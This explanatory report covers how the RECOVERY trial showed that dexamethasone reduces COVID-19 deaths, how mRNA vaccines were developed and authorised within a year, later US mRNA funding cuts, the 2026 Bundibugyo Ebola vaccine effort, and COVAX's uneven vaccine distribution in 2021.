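Britain was late to lock down and slow to accept that the virus was airborne, but its researchers were the first to prove that a drug could reduce deaths from COVID-19. They tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used against inflammation for decades. Nearly every British hospital had it, but nobody knew whether to give it to COVID-19 patients until RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy), a trial run from the University of Oxford, announced its result on 16 June 2020.

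### A drug that experts ranked fourth

Steroids suppress the immune system, which helps if the immune reaction is damaging a patient's lungs but may do harm if the virus is still multiplying. Studies of SARS and MERS had found that patients on steroids took longer to clear the virus. Because of this evidence, early CDC guidance advised against steroids, according to *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19*. In the trial's final report, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) noted that many other guidelines agreed, but that Chinese ones recommended steroids for severe cases and some groups of doctors gave them to as many as half their patients.

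On 9 March 2020 a subcommittee advising the British government ranked steroids fourth among the candidates for a hospital trial, behind the antiviral remdesivir, an HIV drug combination and interferon, according to Horby (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby*. Remdesivir later proved to have a modest benefit and the HIV drugs had none. If doctors had simply followed the best expert opinion of March 2020, they would not have used the steroid dexamethasone.

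### Seventeen days to the first patient

Peter Horby, who led RECOVERY with Martin Landray, originally planned a trial in China. He applied for British funding in February. By the time the funder agreed on 5 March, China had its epidemic under control, and the funder asked him to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU. Horby and Landray had first discussed a British trial on 2 March. Landray finished a draft plan by 6 March, and England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, endorsed the project on 10 March. The team applied for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled its first patient on 19 March, according to Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*.

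### How the trial worked

A doctor enrolling a patient filled in a short web form with the patient's age, other serious illnesses, any help with breathing, and any trial drugs that were unavailable or unsuitable. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the remaining drugs. Staff completed one more form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and NHS records supplied further details. The researchers asked for no extra laboratory measurements. Their main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days.

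Without random assignment, doctors may give an unproven drug to their sickest patients, which can make a useless drug look harmful, or only to those strong enough to take it, which can make it look helpful. When a computer assigns treatments at random, the groups are alike on average, so a large enough difference in deaths can be attributed to the drug.

RECOVERY used no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment. This is a weakness when the outcome is how well patients feel, but much less of one when the outcome is death. About 8% of patients assigned to usual care received a steroid anyway, and 5% of those assigned to dexamethasone did not, so the trial probably understated the drug's effect slightly.

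The trial began with four treatments: dexamethasone, the HIV combination, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the antibiotic azithromycin. They shared most of their comparison group, which saved a great many patients. Suppose that each drug needs 2,000 patients taking it and 4,000 on usual care:

four separate trials = 4 × (2,000 + 4,000) = 24,000 patients

one trial with a shared comparison group = 4 × 2,000 + 4,000 = 12,000 patients

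The disadvantage was that the drugs drew on the same pool of patients, so every week spent confirming that hydroxychloroquine did not work left fewer patients for the other three drugs.

The team could not set a target size in March because nobody knew how many patients would die. It later settled on the 2,000 and 4,000 patients mentioned above, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16%. An independent committee reviewed the results every two weeks, but the people running the trial did not see them. The committee would recommend stopping early for benefit only if the evidence was strong enough to change treatment worldwide. The medicines regulator asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over interim death figures. Sandercock and colleagues, who sat on the committee, report that it settled every request without releasing those figures.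 They feared that early results would end parts of the trial too soon.

### What it found

RECOVERY recruited 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June. Dexamethasone was available and suitable for 9,355 of them. Of these, the computer assigned 2,104 to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone, and the rest received one of the other drugs. The rate ratio in the table compares the two death rates after adjusting for age, and a value below 1 means a lower death rate with dexamethasone.

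| Help with breathing at enrolment | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

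For patients on ventilators,

patients treated per life saved = 1 / (0.414 − 0.293) ≈ 8

The dexamethasone group was, by chance, about a year older on average. After adjusting for age, the death rate among ventilated patients was 12.3 percentage points lower with dexamethasone, which still means about one life saved for every 8 patients treated (plausible range 6 to 16). Among patients on oxygen alone, the adjusted death rate was 4.2 points lower, or one life saved for every 24 patients treated, with a much wider range (15 to 71).

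Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. This difference is less likely to be due to chance than many such differences between groups of patients, because Horby and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance and the benefit rose steadily with the severity of the illness. A later analysis of seven trials, including RECOVERY, confirmed the benefit for critically ill patients. The result also makes biological sense. In an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the clinical researcher Nicholas White explained that by the time most patients reached hospital, the amount of virus had already fallen and their own immune reaction was doing the damage. The old guidelines' caution about steroids was therefore reasonable, but it was mistaken for the patients most likely to die.

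British hospitals adopted the drug on the day of the announcement. In March 2021 NHS England estimated that it had already saved 22,000 lives in the UK and 1 million worldwide. With the trial's mix of patients on oxygen and on ventilators, doctors save about one life for every 17 people they treat, so saving that many would mean treating roughly 375,000 patients in the UK and 17 million worldwide. The global figure is therefore very hard to check. Both figures may also overstate the trial's effect, since some doctors were already using steroids and another trial would eventually have found the benefit. Saving even a small fraction of those lives would still be a remarkable return on an initial grant of £2.1 million.

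### Many trials, few answers

Researchers elsewhere were not idle. By October 2020 they had set up hundreds of trials, but most were too small to detect anything except an enormous benefit. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers 251 trials with reported results, and the median size was 101 patients. The standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces in a difference between two death rates, shows why this is hopeless:

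standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of patients in the two groups. If a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 16%, the expected result with 50 patients in each group is 10 deaths against 8. The standard error is then 7.7 percentage points, almost twice the 4-point benefit the researchers are looking for. With groups of 2,000 and 4,000 patients, it falls to 1.0 point.

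Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official who led the US government's work on COVID-19 drugs, estimated in 2020 that only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients receiving the same treatment) would yield data that anyone could act on (Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*). PharmTech (2021) reported her later figure for whole trials, which was that 5% of more than 400 worldwide were both randomised and large enough to be likely to give a clear answer.

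Eight small trials of the arthritis drug tocilizumab preceded RECOVERY's result, according to White's report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Their estimates ranged from a 32% reduction in the death rate to a death rate two and a half times as high, and their combined result was compatible with both benefit and harm. Fewer than 500 patients died across the eight trials. RECOVERY's comparison included 1,350 deaths, which provided enough data to show that the drug reduced the death rate by about 15%.

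Pooling small trials can help, but only if they test the same treatment in similar patients and measure the same outcome. It cannot make up for the lack of a comparison group. American doctors gave convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, to more than 100,000 people outside randomised trials. RECOVERY randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care and found no benefit. The United States had enough patients and plasma for several trials of that size.

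### Why Britain could do it

Only 11 of the 251 trials with reported results were British, compared with 26 American and 40 Iranian. Britain did better by running fewer trials and filling them with patients. The DisCoVeRy trial tested some of the same drugs as RECOVERY on 603 patients at 30 sites in France and Luxembourg in 2020, according to *An Update on SARS-CoV-2 Clinical Trial Results*. At its peak in April, RECOVERY recruited that many patients in less than two days.

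Much of the advantage came from the National Health Service (NHS). One ethical approval and one regulatory approval covered 176 hospital organisations, which used standard contracts and had research nurses paid from a national budget. The NHS also kept central records, so researchers could follow patients who moved to another hospital.

But Britain had the same health service before the pandemic, and White describes its research bureaucracy then as obstructive and its trials as increasingly slow and expensive. The government changed that by choosing which studies to prioritise. A national panel received 1,600 applications for priority support and approved 101. On 1 April 2020 the UK's chief medical officers asked doctors to recruit for the priority trials and to stop prescribing unproven drugs outside trials. *Chapter 3* of the technical report for their successors says that reviews which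 normally took months often took days, but that prioritisation also slowed or stopped other medical research, which was slow to restart.

American officials had fewer ways to direct research. Many trials were outside the FDA's legal reach, and the agency probably lacked the staff to oversee them all anyway, according to Citeline's *US FDA Could Have Avoided Clinical Data Waste*. Researchers could generally open trials only at established sites, so enrolment was often slow despite millions of infections (Global Cause). The US government began organising its own programme of large trials in mid-April, four weeks after RECOVERY started recruiting. Woodcock later said the country had needed a simple trial of existing drugs early on (Pink Sheet's *US Needed Simple Pragmatic COVID-19 Trial For Repurposing Candidates, Woodcock Says*).

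Horby believes that Britain was right to act independently, because countries that sought close international alignment "largely failed" to produce timely results. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and there are exceptions such as REMAP-CAP, which ran in intensive care units in several countries and also found benefits from steroids and tocilizumab. A national health service made a large trial much easier, but researchers could run one without it if they had agreed on a common plan.

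### How much of the wait was avoidable?

In the spring of 2020, doctors did not know which treatments worked against COVID-19, so the weeks needed to recruit and follow patients were a technical bottleneck. RECOVERY took 89 days from its first patient to the announcement of an effective treatment. It could hardly have started much sooner in Britain, which had few patients before March.

RECOVERY would have reached its final size at least three weeks earlier if it had recruited patients twice as fast. It enrolled about 10,000 people in its first two months but only 1,300 in the last three weeks, as the first wave subsided. Only about 10% of the UK's hospital patients with COVID-19 joined, while some hospitals recruited 60% of those eligible. Outside Britain, researchers had the same drugs and statistical methods but had not organised enough patients into one trial, so most of the delay in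 learning which drugs worked was a governance failure.

However well organised it was, RECOVERY could only test the drugs available. White told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that no drugs specifically for coronaviruses existed when the pandemic began. Ten of the COVID-19 treatments that the trial tested showed no benefit. Four reduced deaths, and three of those worked by calming the immune system rather than attacking the virus.

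### The Inquiry's verdict, and what happened to the trial

Hallett published the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Report*, on vaccines and treatments, on 16 April 2026. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she calls dexamethasone "arguably the single most important therapeutic of the pandemic" and wants future governments to keep trial approval and recruitment fast. She also recommends a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the UK's readiness to develop, buy and make drugs and vaccines. Her main criticism of how the UK used treatments concerns antivirals for people outside hospital, some of whom could not tell whether they were eligible.

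Her report attributes part of RECOVERY's speed to preparation. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, a government research funder commissioned eight "hibernated" studies that researchers could activate in an emergency, and one of them informed the trial's design, according to a summary by the trial.

By late 2021 the system was weakening. Horby and Landray began asking for supplies of the antiviral molnupiravir on 12 October, but the government had disbanded the panel that recommended drugs for trials. It reconvened the panel, which made its recommendation on 13 December. The government then refused to supply the drug, and agreed only after Horby and Landray wrote to the Chief Medical Officer. The first patient joined on 24 January 2022. The comparison ended with 923 patients, too few to rule out a modest benefit, even though the same team was working with the same hospitals as in 2020.

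Public funders later wound down the pandemic trial networks. They asked RECOVERY to return its unspent money and rejected a proposal to use it for influenza research. The trial now studies influenza and pneumonia with support from Flu Lab, which funds work on influenza, and has recruited more than 3,500 patients.

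## How mRNA vaccines arrived within a year

RECOVERY could test dexamethasone quickly because the drug already existed. A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, Hallett noted when she published her report on vaccines and treatments. But American regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines within 12 months of the genome's release, one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech and the other from Moderna. The companies were finishing work that other scientists had begun decades earlier.

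### How the vaccines work

Most older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus, or one of its proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains only messenger RNA, the genetic instructions for making a protein. With the COVID-19 vaccines, cells near the injection site take up the mRNA and use it to make the spike, the surface protein that lets the coronavirus enter cells. The immune system then produces antibodies against the spike, and T cells that kill infected cells. The mRNA breaks down within days.

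The main advantage of mRNA vaccines is speed. Manufacturers use almost the same process whatever protein the mRNA encodes, so they need only a new sequence to start on a new vaccine. Producing a protein vaccine pure enough for a clinical trial typically takes more than a year, while an RNA or DNA vaccine takes weeks, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes how the US National Institutes of Health and Moderna designed their vaccine.

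### What scientists had solved before 2020

Cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection, which causes inflammation and stops them making much protein from it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found that replacing uridine, one of the four nucleosides that make up RNA, with a slightly modified version largely prevented this reaction. Pfizer and Moderna both replaced every uridine in their vaccines.

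The German company CureVac used unmodified uridine. Side effects limited its vaccine to a small dose of 12 micrograms, and the vaccine was only 48% effective in a large trial. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac faced newer variants, but it suggests that the modification mattered.

Delivery was another problem. Enzymes in the body quickly destroy bare mRNA, and its negative charge keeps it out of cells. Chemists solved this by enclosing it in tiny fatty particles made with lipids whose charge depends on acidity:

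share of lipids with a positive charge = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

Suppose the lipids' pKa, the pH at which half of them carry a charge, is 6.5. At pH 5.0, where Corbett and colleagues mixed the ingredients, 97% of the lipids are charged and bind to the mRNA. In blood, at pH 7.4, only 11% are charged, so the particles are much less toxic than ones with permanently charged lipids. A cell that takes in a particle encloses it in an acidic compartment. At pH 5.5, the charged share rises to 91%, which helps the lipids break the compartment open and release the mRNA. The FDA had approved patisiran, a drug that used such particles, in 2018.

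The third problem was the shape of the spike, which changes drastically when the virus fuses with a cell. Antibodies against the later shape are mostly useless, because by then the virus is already getting in. Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. In the 1960s a vaccine containing killed RSV made later infections worse, and two children died. In 2013 scientists at the National Institutes of Health worked out the shape the RSV fusion protein has before fusion, and showed that holding it in that shape produced much better antibodies.

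They and their colleagues then looked for a way to do the same with coronaviruses, using MERS as their model. They replaced two of the spike's amino acids with proline, which is stiff and stops that part of the protein from springing into its later shape. The same change worked for the spikes of SARS and a common cold coronavirus. Corbett and colleagues also put the stabilised MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine and gave it to mice, which then survived an otherwise lethal infection. The RSV vaccine had shown that vaccination could make a later infection worse, but mice that received too little of the MERS vaccine for full protection did not become sicker than unvaccinated ones.

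### From genome to authorisation

The researchers therefore had very little left to design in January 2020. Within 24 hours of the genome's release, they had added the two prolines to the new spike on a computer, without testing the change in an experiment. Moderna began making vaccine for the first trial within five days of the release.

The table follows Moderna's vaccine from the genome to its emergency use authorization. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 extends this to hundreds of people, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease.

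| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 16 March to 29 May | 74 |
| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | 29 May to 27 July | 59 |
| Phase 3, until the first efficacy result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Final analysis and application to the FDA | 16 to 30 November | 14 |
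| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 343 |

Design took less than 1% of the time, while the 245 days from the first volunteer to the first efficacy result took 71%. The phases overlapped, so the table counts each one only until the next began. Large-scale manufacture has no row because it ran alongside the trials.

Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first dose on 23 April, 38 days after Moderna, but started phase 3 on the same day as Moderna. They had planned all the phases as a single trial, which began with several candidate vaccines. They reported their first efficacy result on 9 November, applied to the FDA on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December, a week before Moderna.

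### Paying before the results

A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a factory, because most experimental vaccines fail. If the last trial takes four months and the factory takes six, the difference is simple:

one after the other = 4 + 6 = 10 months

both at once = max(4, 6) = 6 months

The disadvantage is that the factory may be useless. If a government pays $500 million for each of six factories and only two of the vaccines work, it wastes $2 billion, which is less than an hour of American economic output. A company still has good reason to wait, because it would bear the whole loss while the rest of society got most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine.

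The US government took on much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed, which it announced in May 2020. The programme was a partnership between the health and defence departments, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov’t Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). It backed six vaccines using three technologies. Moderna received about $955 million for development and then a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

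Pfizer was large enough to run its trials without public money, although BioNTech had a German government grant and both companies benefited from a guaranteed buyer. Moderna needed more help. The company told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists had founded it in 2010 to develop mRNA medicines. It had never sold a product or run a phase 3 trial.

Britain also bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. In March 2020 its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, created a Vaccine Taskforce outside the health department. Kate Bingham, the investor who later led the taskforce, said in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the civil servants who first ran it knew little about the drug industry. Vallance therefore added a board of outside experts. Another witness told the Inquiry (2025) that Britain had no factory that could make mRNA vaccines. The country depended on these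 early contracts for its supply.

### What the trials found

In both phase 3 trials, a computer randomly assigned half the volunteers to the vaccine and half to injections of salt water. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers assessing them knew who had received which. The researchers then waited for people to fall ill and compared the two groups:

efficacy = 1 − (share of vaccinated people who fell ill / share of placebo group who fell ill)

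Polack and colleagues (2020) published the Pfizer-BioNTech results, and Baden and colleagues (2021) published Moderna's.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Minimum age | 16 | 18 |
| Two doses of | 30 micrograms | 100 micrograms |
| Days between doses | 21 | 28 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |

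For Pfizer, the main analysis covered 18,198 vaccinated people and 18,325 in the placebo group, so

efficacy = 1 − (8/18,198) / (162/18,325) = 95%

Before the trials, the FDA had said that it would accept 50% efficacy. Results this strong were very unlikely to be due to chance. Severe cases were rare but also suggested that the vaccines worked, as all 30 in Moderna's trial were in the placebo group. The trials measured only symptomatic illness over about two months, so they could not show how long protection would last or how well it would hold against later variants.

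### Could vaccines have come sooner?

Because the design was ready in January, some people argue that most of the following 11 months were unnecessary. Many of them favoured human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus. Ordinary trials need tens of thousands of people because few participants catch the disease. In Pfizer's trial, less than 1% of the placebo group caught it during the period in which cases were counted. If researchers could infect half of an unvaccinated group, a trial with 40 vaccinated and 40 unvaccinated volunteers might be enough. They would expect 20 infections in the unvaccinated group and, if the vaccine was 90% effective, 2 in the vaccinated group.

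To prepare for such trials, researchers have to grow a pure stock of virus, find a dose that infects people reliably and set up isolation rooms. The British government announced funding for the first COVID-19 challenge study on 20 October 2020, and doctors infected the first volunteer 137 days later. At that pace, a programme that began on 16 March 2020 would have infected its first volunteer on 31 July. Finding the right dose would have taken some weeks more, so a vaccine result might have come in October, a few weeks before Pfizer's.

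COVID-19 killed roughly 1 in 10,000 infected people in their mid-twenties, so a challenge trial that deliberately infected 100 of them would have had about a 1% chance of causing a death. Many people accept larger risks for less important reasons, and tens of thousands volunteered for challenge trials. A stronger objection is that testing a vaccine on 80 healthy young adults would reveal little about older people or uncommon side effects, so regulators would still have wanted a large ordinary trial. Challenge trials would probably have been more useful for comparing vaccines or testing whether a smaller dose worked.

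The evidence is stronger that Moderna's large phase 3 trial could have started earlier. BioNTech and Pfizer went from first dose to phase 3 in 95 days, while Moderna took 133. At its rivals' pace, Moderna would have started phase 3 on 19 June instead of 27 July, and it announced on 11 June that it had made enough vaccine to begin. Starting then would have saved up to five weeks, but perhaps less, because the trial would have missed part of the autumn wave, when cases accumulated quickly.

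Skipping the early phases altogether would have been much riskier. In Moderna's phase 1 trial, 3 of the 14 people who received two doses of 250 micrograms had severe reactions, so the company used a lower dose in later trials. Pfizer and BioNTech chose between their two best candidates only days before phase 3, after finding that one caused fewer side effects. A company that guessed the dose or candidate wrong could have lost months, or given tens of thousands of people a vaccine they would not tolerate.

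The third possibility is earlier authorisation. Pfizer originally planned to check its results after 32 cases. In late October, with the FDA's knowledge, it dropped that check and stopped testing samples while it and the FDA discussed a new plan. By the time testing resumed in November, there were 94 cases. The pause probably made little difference to the date of authorisation, because the FDA also required half the volunteers to have at least two months of follow-up after their second dose, and Pfizer met that condition only in mid-November.

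With one month of follow-up and a check at 32 cases, Pfizer could probably have applied at the end of October, about three weeks sooner. The additional month gave some reassurance that protection did not fade at once, but it was a poor way to find rare side effects. If none of n vaccinated people has a particular side effect, there is 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/n:

3 / 21,720 ≈ 1 in 7,000

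A trial needs more volunteers to detect rarer side effects, and watching the same volunteers for longer does not help much. Millions of people had received mRNA vaccines before doctors discovered that the vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

Public trust was a better reason for the two-month rule. President Donald Trump had suggested that a vaccine might arrive before the election on 3 November, and Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans willing to take one had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September. An application just before the election, under looser rules, might have lowered that share further. The FDA took 21 days to review Pfizer's application, and Britain authorised the same vaccine 9 days before the United States. American reviewers reanalysed the raw data and held a public meeting. These steps probably justified a few days' delay,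 but it isn't clear that they justified all nine.

### Authorisation without enough doses

These savings are smaller than they look because factories were still producing few doses. Authorising a vaccine earlier lets people use existing stock sooner, but it does not speed up production. Pfizer had planned to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that target after problems with its raw material supply. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses to the United States, according to the US Government Accountability Office. At two doses per person, that was enough for about a tenth of the population.

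Even a small early supply could have saved many lives. About 1.3 million Americans lived in nursing homes, and COVID-19 was killing some 5,000 of them a week in December. Protecting all of them three weeks earlier with a vaccine that prevented 80% of those deaths would have saved about 12,000 lives. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes staff could have reached every home at once. By 30 December the federal government had distributed 12.4 million doses, but states had given only 2.8 million of them. Operation Warp Speed had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by then. It had spent heavily on making vaccines but relied on state health departments, which had little money to prepare, to do most of the work of vaccinating people.

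For mass vaccination, building more factories in the spring of 2020 would have been the more valuable change. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or over $5,800 a course on average. Capacity beyond that was worth less, roughly $600 to $1,000 a course, but still far more than the $6 to $40 governments were paying. However, nobody had made an mRNA vaccine on this scale, and the special lipids it required were scarce everywhere. No country built enough capacity in 2020, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage was a governance failure.

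On 30 December 2020, Britain found a quicker way to stretch its supply by extending the gap between doses from 3 weeks to as many as 12, so that more people could have a first dose. The trials had not tested this schedule, so ministers only had to decide to go beyond the trial evidence. The FDA rejected the idea, but later data supported it.

### The United States withdraws from mRNA

Hallett warned in April 2026 that Britain must not let its ability to develop vaccines decline. The US government had already begun to dismantle part of its own. In May 2025 it cancelled Moderna's contract of nearly $600 million to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which had financed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, would end or cut back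 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. It let a few projects in their final stages continue.

The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". This is partly true, because protection against infection faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and the results from 2020 are hard to reconcile with a general claim of failure. His department wants to fund whole-virus vaccines and new technologies instead. Whole-virus vaccines have a long record, but factories must grow large amounts of virus to make them, so they are a poor substitute when speed matters most.

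Madad argued in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, that the cuts put millions of lives at risk. Nobody can check that number before the next pandemic, but the effect on preparation is easier to see, because the cancelled work was the kind that had made a vaccine possible within days in January 2020. Officials have also told staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose scientists helped design Moderna's vaccine, to remove references to pandemic preparedness from its website (CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*).

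American policy has been less consistent in 2026. The FDA first refused to consider Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, reversed that decision about a week later, and approved the vaccine on 5 August for people aged 50 and over (CBS News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*). In a trial, the vaccine was up to 27% more effective than a standard one (Cameron, *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*), which further undermines Kennedy's reason for the cuts. Jeff Coller, an RNA scientist at Johns Hopkins University, did not think the approval meant the administration had changed its view of mRNA (Live Science, *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*). The approval also does not restore funding for vaccines that have no market until a pandemic begins.

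### The 100 Days Mission meets Ebola

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development, leads the 100 Days Mission. Its *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) defines the goal as having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, about a third of the time that COVID-19 vaccines took. Part of the plan is to identify which proteins to copy from other viruses, as researchers had done for coronaviruses, because an mRNA factory is little help without that knowledge. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families that infect people.

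The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared on 15 May 2026 became a severe test of pandemic defence. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type, and no approved vaccine existed for it. By 29 November the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

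The early steps in developing vaccines for the Bundibugyo emergency were fast, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). CEPI had funded three vaccine projects within two weeks of the international emergency declaration, and the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of a University of Oxford vaccine. The first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, acknowledge that the effort had not changed the course of the epidemic and that no vaccine had been approved after 100 days.

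The later stages were no faster than in 2020. A large trial began in October with an existing vaccine against the Zaire type of Ebola. The Oxford vaccine joined on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after the outbreak was declared, the same time Moderna took in 2020 to get from the release of the coronavirus genome to the start of phase 3. Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo virus should enter the trial soon. The US State Department helps fund the CEPI programme that supports that vaccine, a year after the US health department stopped launching its own mRNA vaccine projects.

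Because Ebola spreads less easily than COVID-19, researchers are vaccinating the contacts of confirmed patients instead of recruiting people across a large city and waiting for cases. This requires health workers to find those contacts in time. Lurie and Kelland warned in August that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign, and that CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delaying the late-stage trials. In September Ethiopia, Norway and Britain promised CEPI $240 million, but for its 2027 to 2031 plan (CEPI, 2026). The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, although nobody yet knows whether it works.

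## Sharing vaccines between countries

By January 2021 the world had several effective vaccines but far too few doses. Four organisations had set up COVAX in April 2020 to stop rich countries from buying up most of the vaccine, as they had in the 2009 influenza pandemic. CEPI supported vaccine development and manufacturing. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, pooled the orders. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, coordinated purchasing and shipping, and WHO advised on who should get doses first.

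### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX had two kinds of member. Richer countries paid for their own doses, while donors paid for 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. Both kinds were buying a form of insurance, because nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work. If each candidate has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, then with n candidates

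chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

If each vaccine candidate has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with one candidate and 92% with five. Few small countries could afford contracts for five candidates, but a large group of them could. COVAX eventually signed agreements for 11 vaccines, of which ten won regulatory approval, according to Gavi (2022).

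The plan was to supply up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million were for the 92 poorer countries, up to 950 million for the countries that paid, and up to 100 million for refugees and others whom no government would vaccinate. The poorer countries' share was meant to cover about 20% of their people, which Gavi (2023) describes as enough for health workers, older people and others at high risk in most countries.

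### What it delivered in 2021

COVAX distributed almost 1 billion doses by the end of 2021, half of its overall target. About 833 million went to low- and middle-income countries, according to Itad, a consultancy that evaluated the scheme. That was 88% of the 950 million target for these countries, which COVAX reached in mid-January 2022.

Most of the doses came very late, which made the shortfall worse than it looks. COVAX had distributed only 280.5 million by 15 September, according to The Conversation, so about 70% of the year's supply arrived in the last three and a half months. Many countries had already been through their Delta wave by then. The doses were also unevenly spread. Watson and colleagues count 41 countries that had not fully vaccinated 20% of their eligible population by 8 December, 25 of them low-income.

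According to modelling that COVAX commissioned from Imperial College London, its doses still prevented 857,000 deaths in the poorer countries by late 2021. Those doses made up 24% of the countries' supply but prevented only 13% of the deaths that vaccines averted there, probably in part because they came so late.

### The queue for doses

Early orders by rich countries were the first cause of the delay. COVAX began with no money, and while it recruited members and raised funds, governments with cash signed their own contracts. By April 2021, buyers had confirmed orders for 8.9 billion doses. High-income countries had ordered 4.7 billion of them and COVAX 1.12 billion, according to *What have we learned in one year of COVAX?* (Taylor, 2021). High-income countries have about 16% of the world's people, so they had ordered nearly four doses per person.

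The difference in early investment was even larger. Operation Warp Speed spent $12.4 billion on developing and making vaccines, or $38 per American. The equivalent part of COVAX had $1.7 billion, or about 22 cents for each person in the world, according to the Center for Global Development's *Lessons for R&D and Manufacturing Investment for Equitable COVID-19 and Pandemic Response*. COVAX eventually raised more than $12 billion in total, but donors were often slow to pay what they had promised, and manufacturers supplied earlier customers first.

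The second cause was India's halt to vaccine exports. COVAX had planned to get much of its early supply from the Serum Institute of India, which made the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When a huge wave of infections hit India in April 2021, the government effectively banned exports. Hundreds of millions of doses intended for COVAX went to Indians instead.

The doses India kept helped its vaccination campaign prevent an estimated 3.6 million deaths in 2021. The Serum Institute's vaccine accounted for over 80% of the doses given in that campaign. Because India is itself a lower-middle-income country, the export ban mostly moved vaccine from some poor people to others. The ban was easy to defend in April but less so by September, because COVAX still did not know when exports would resume.

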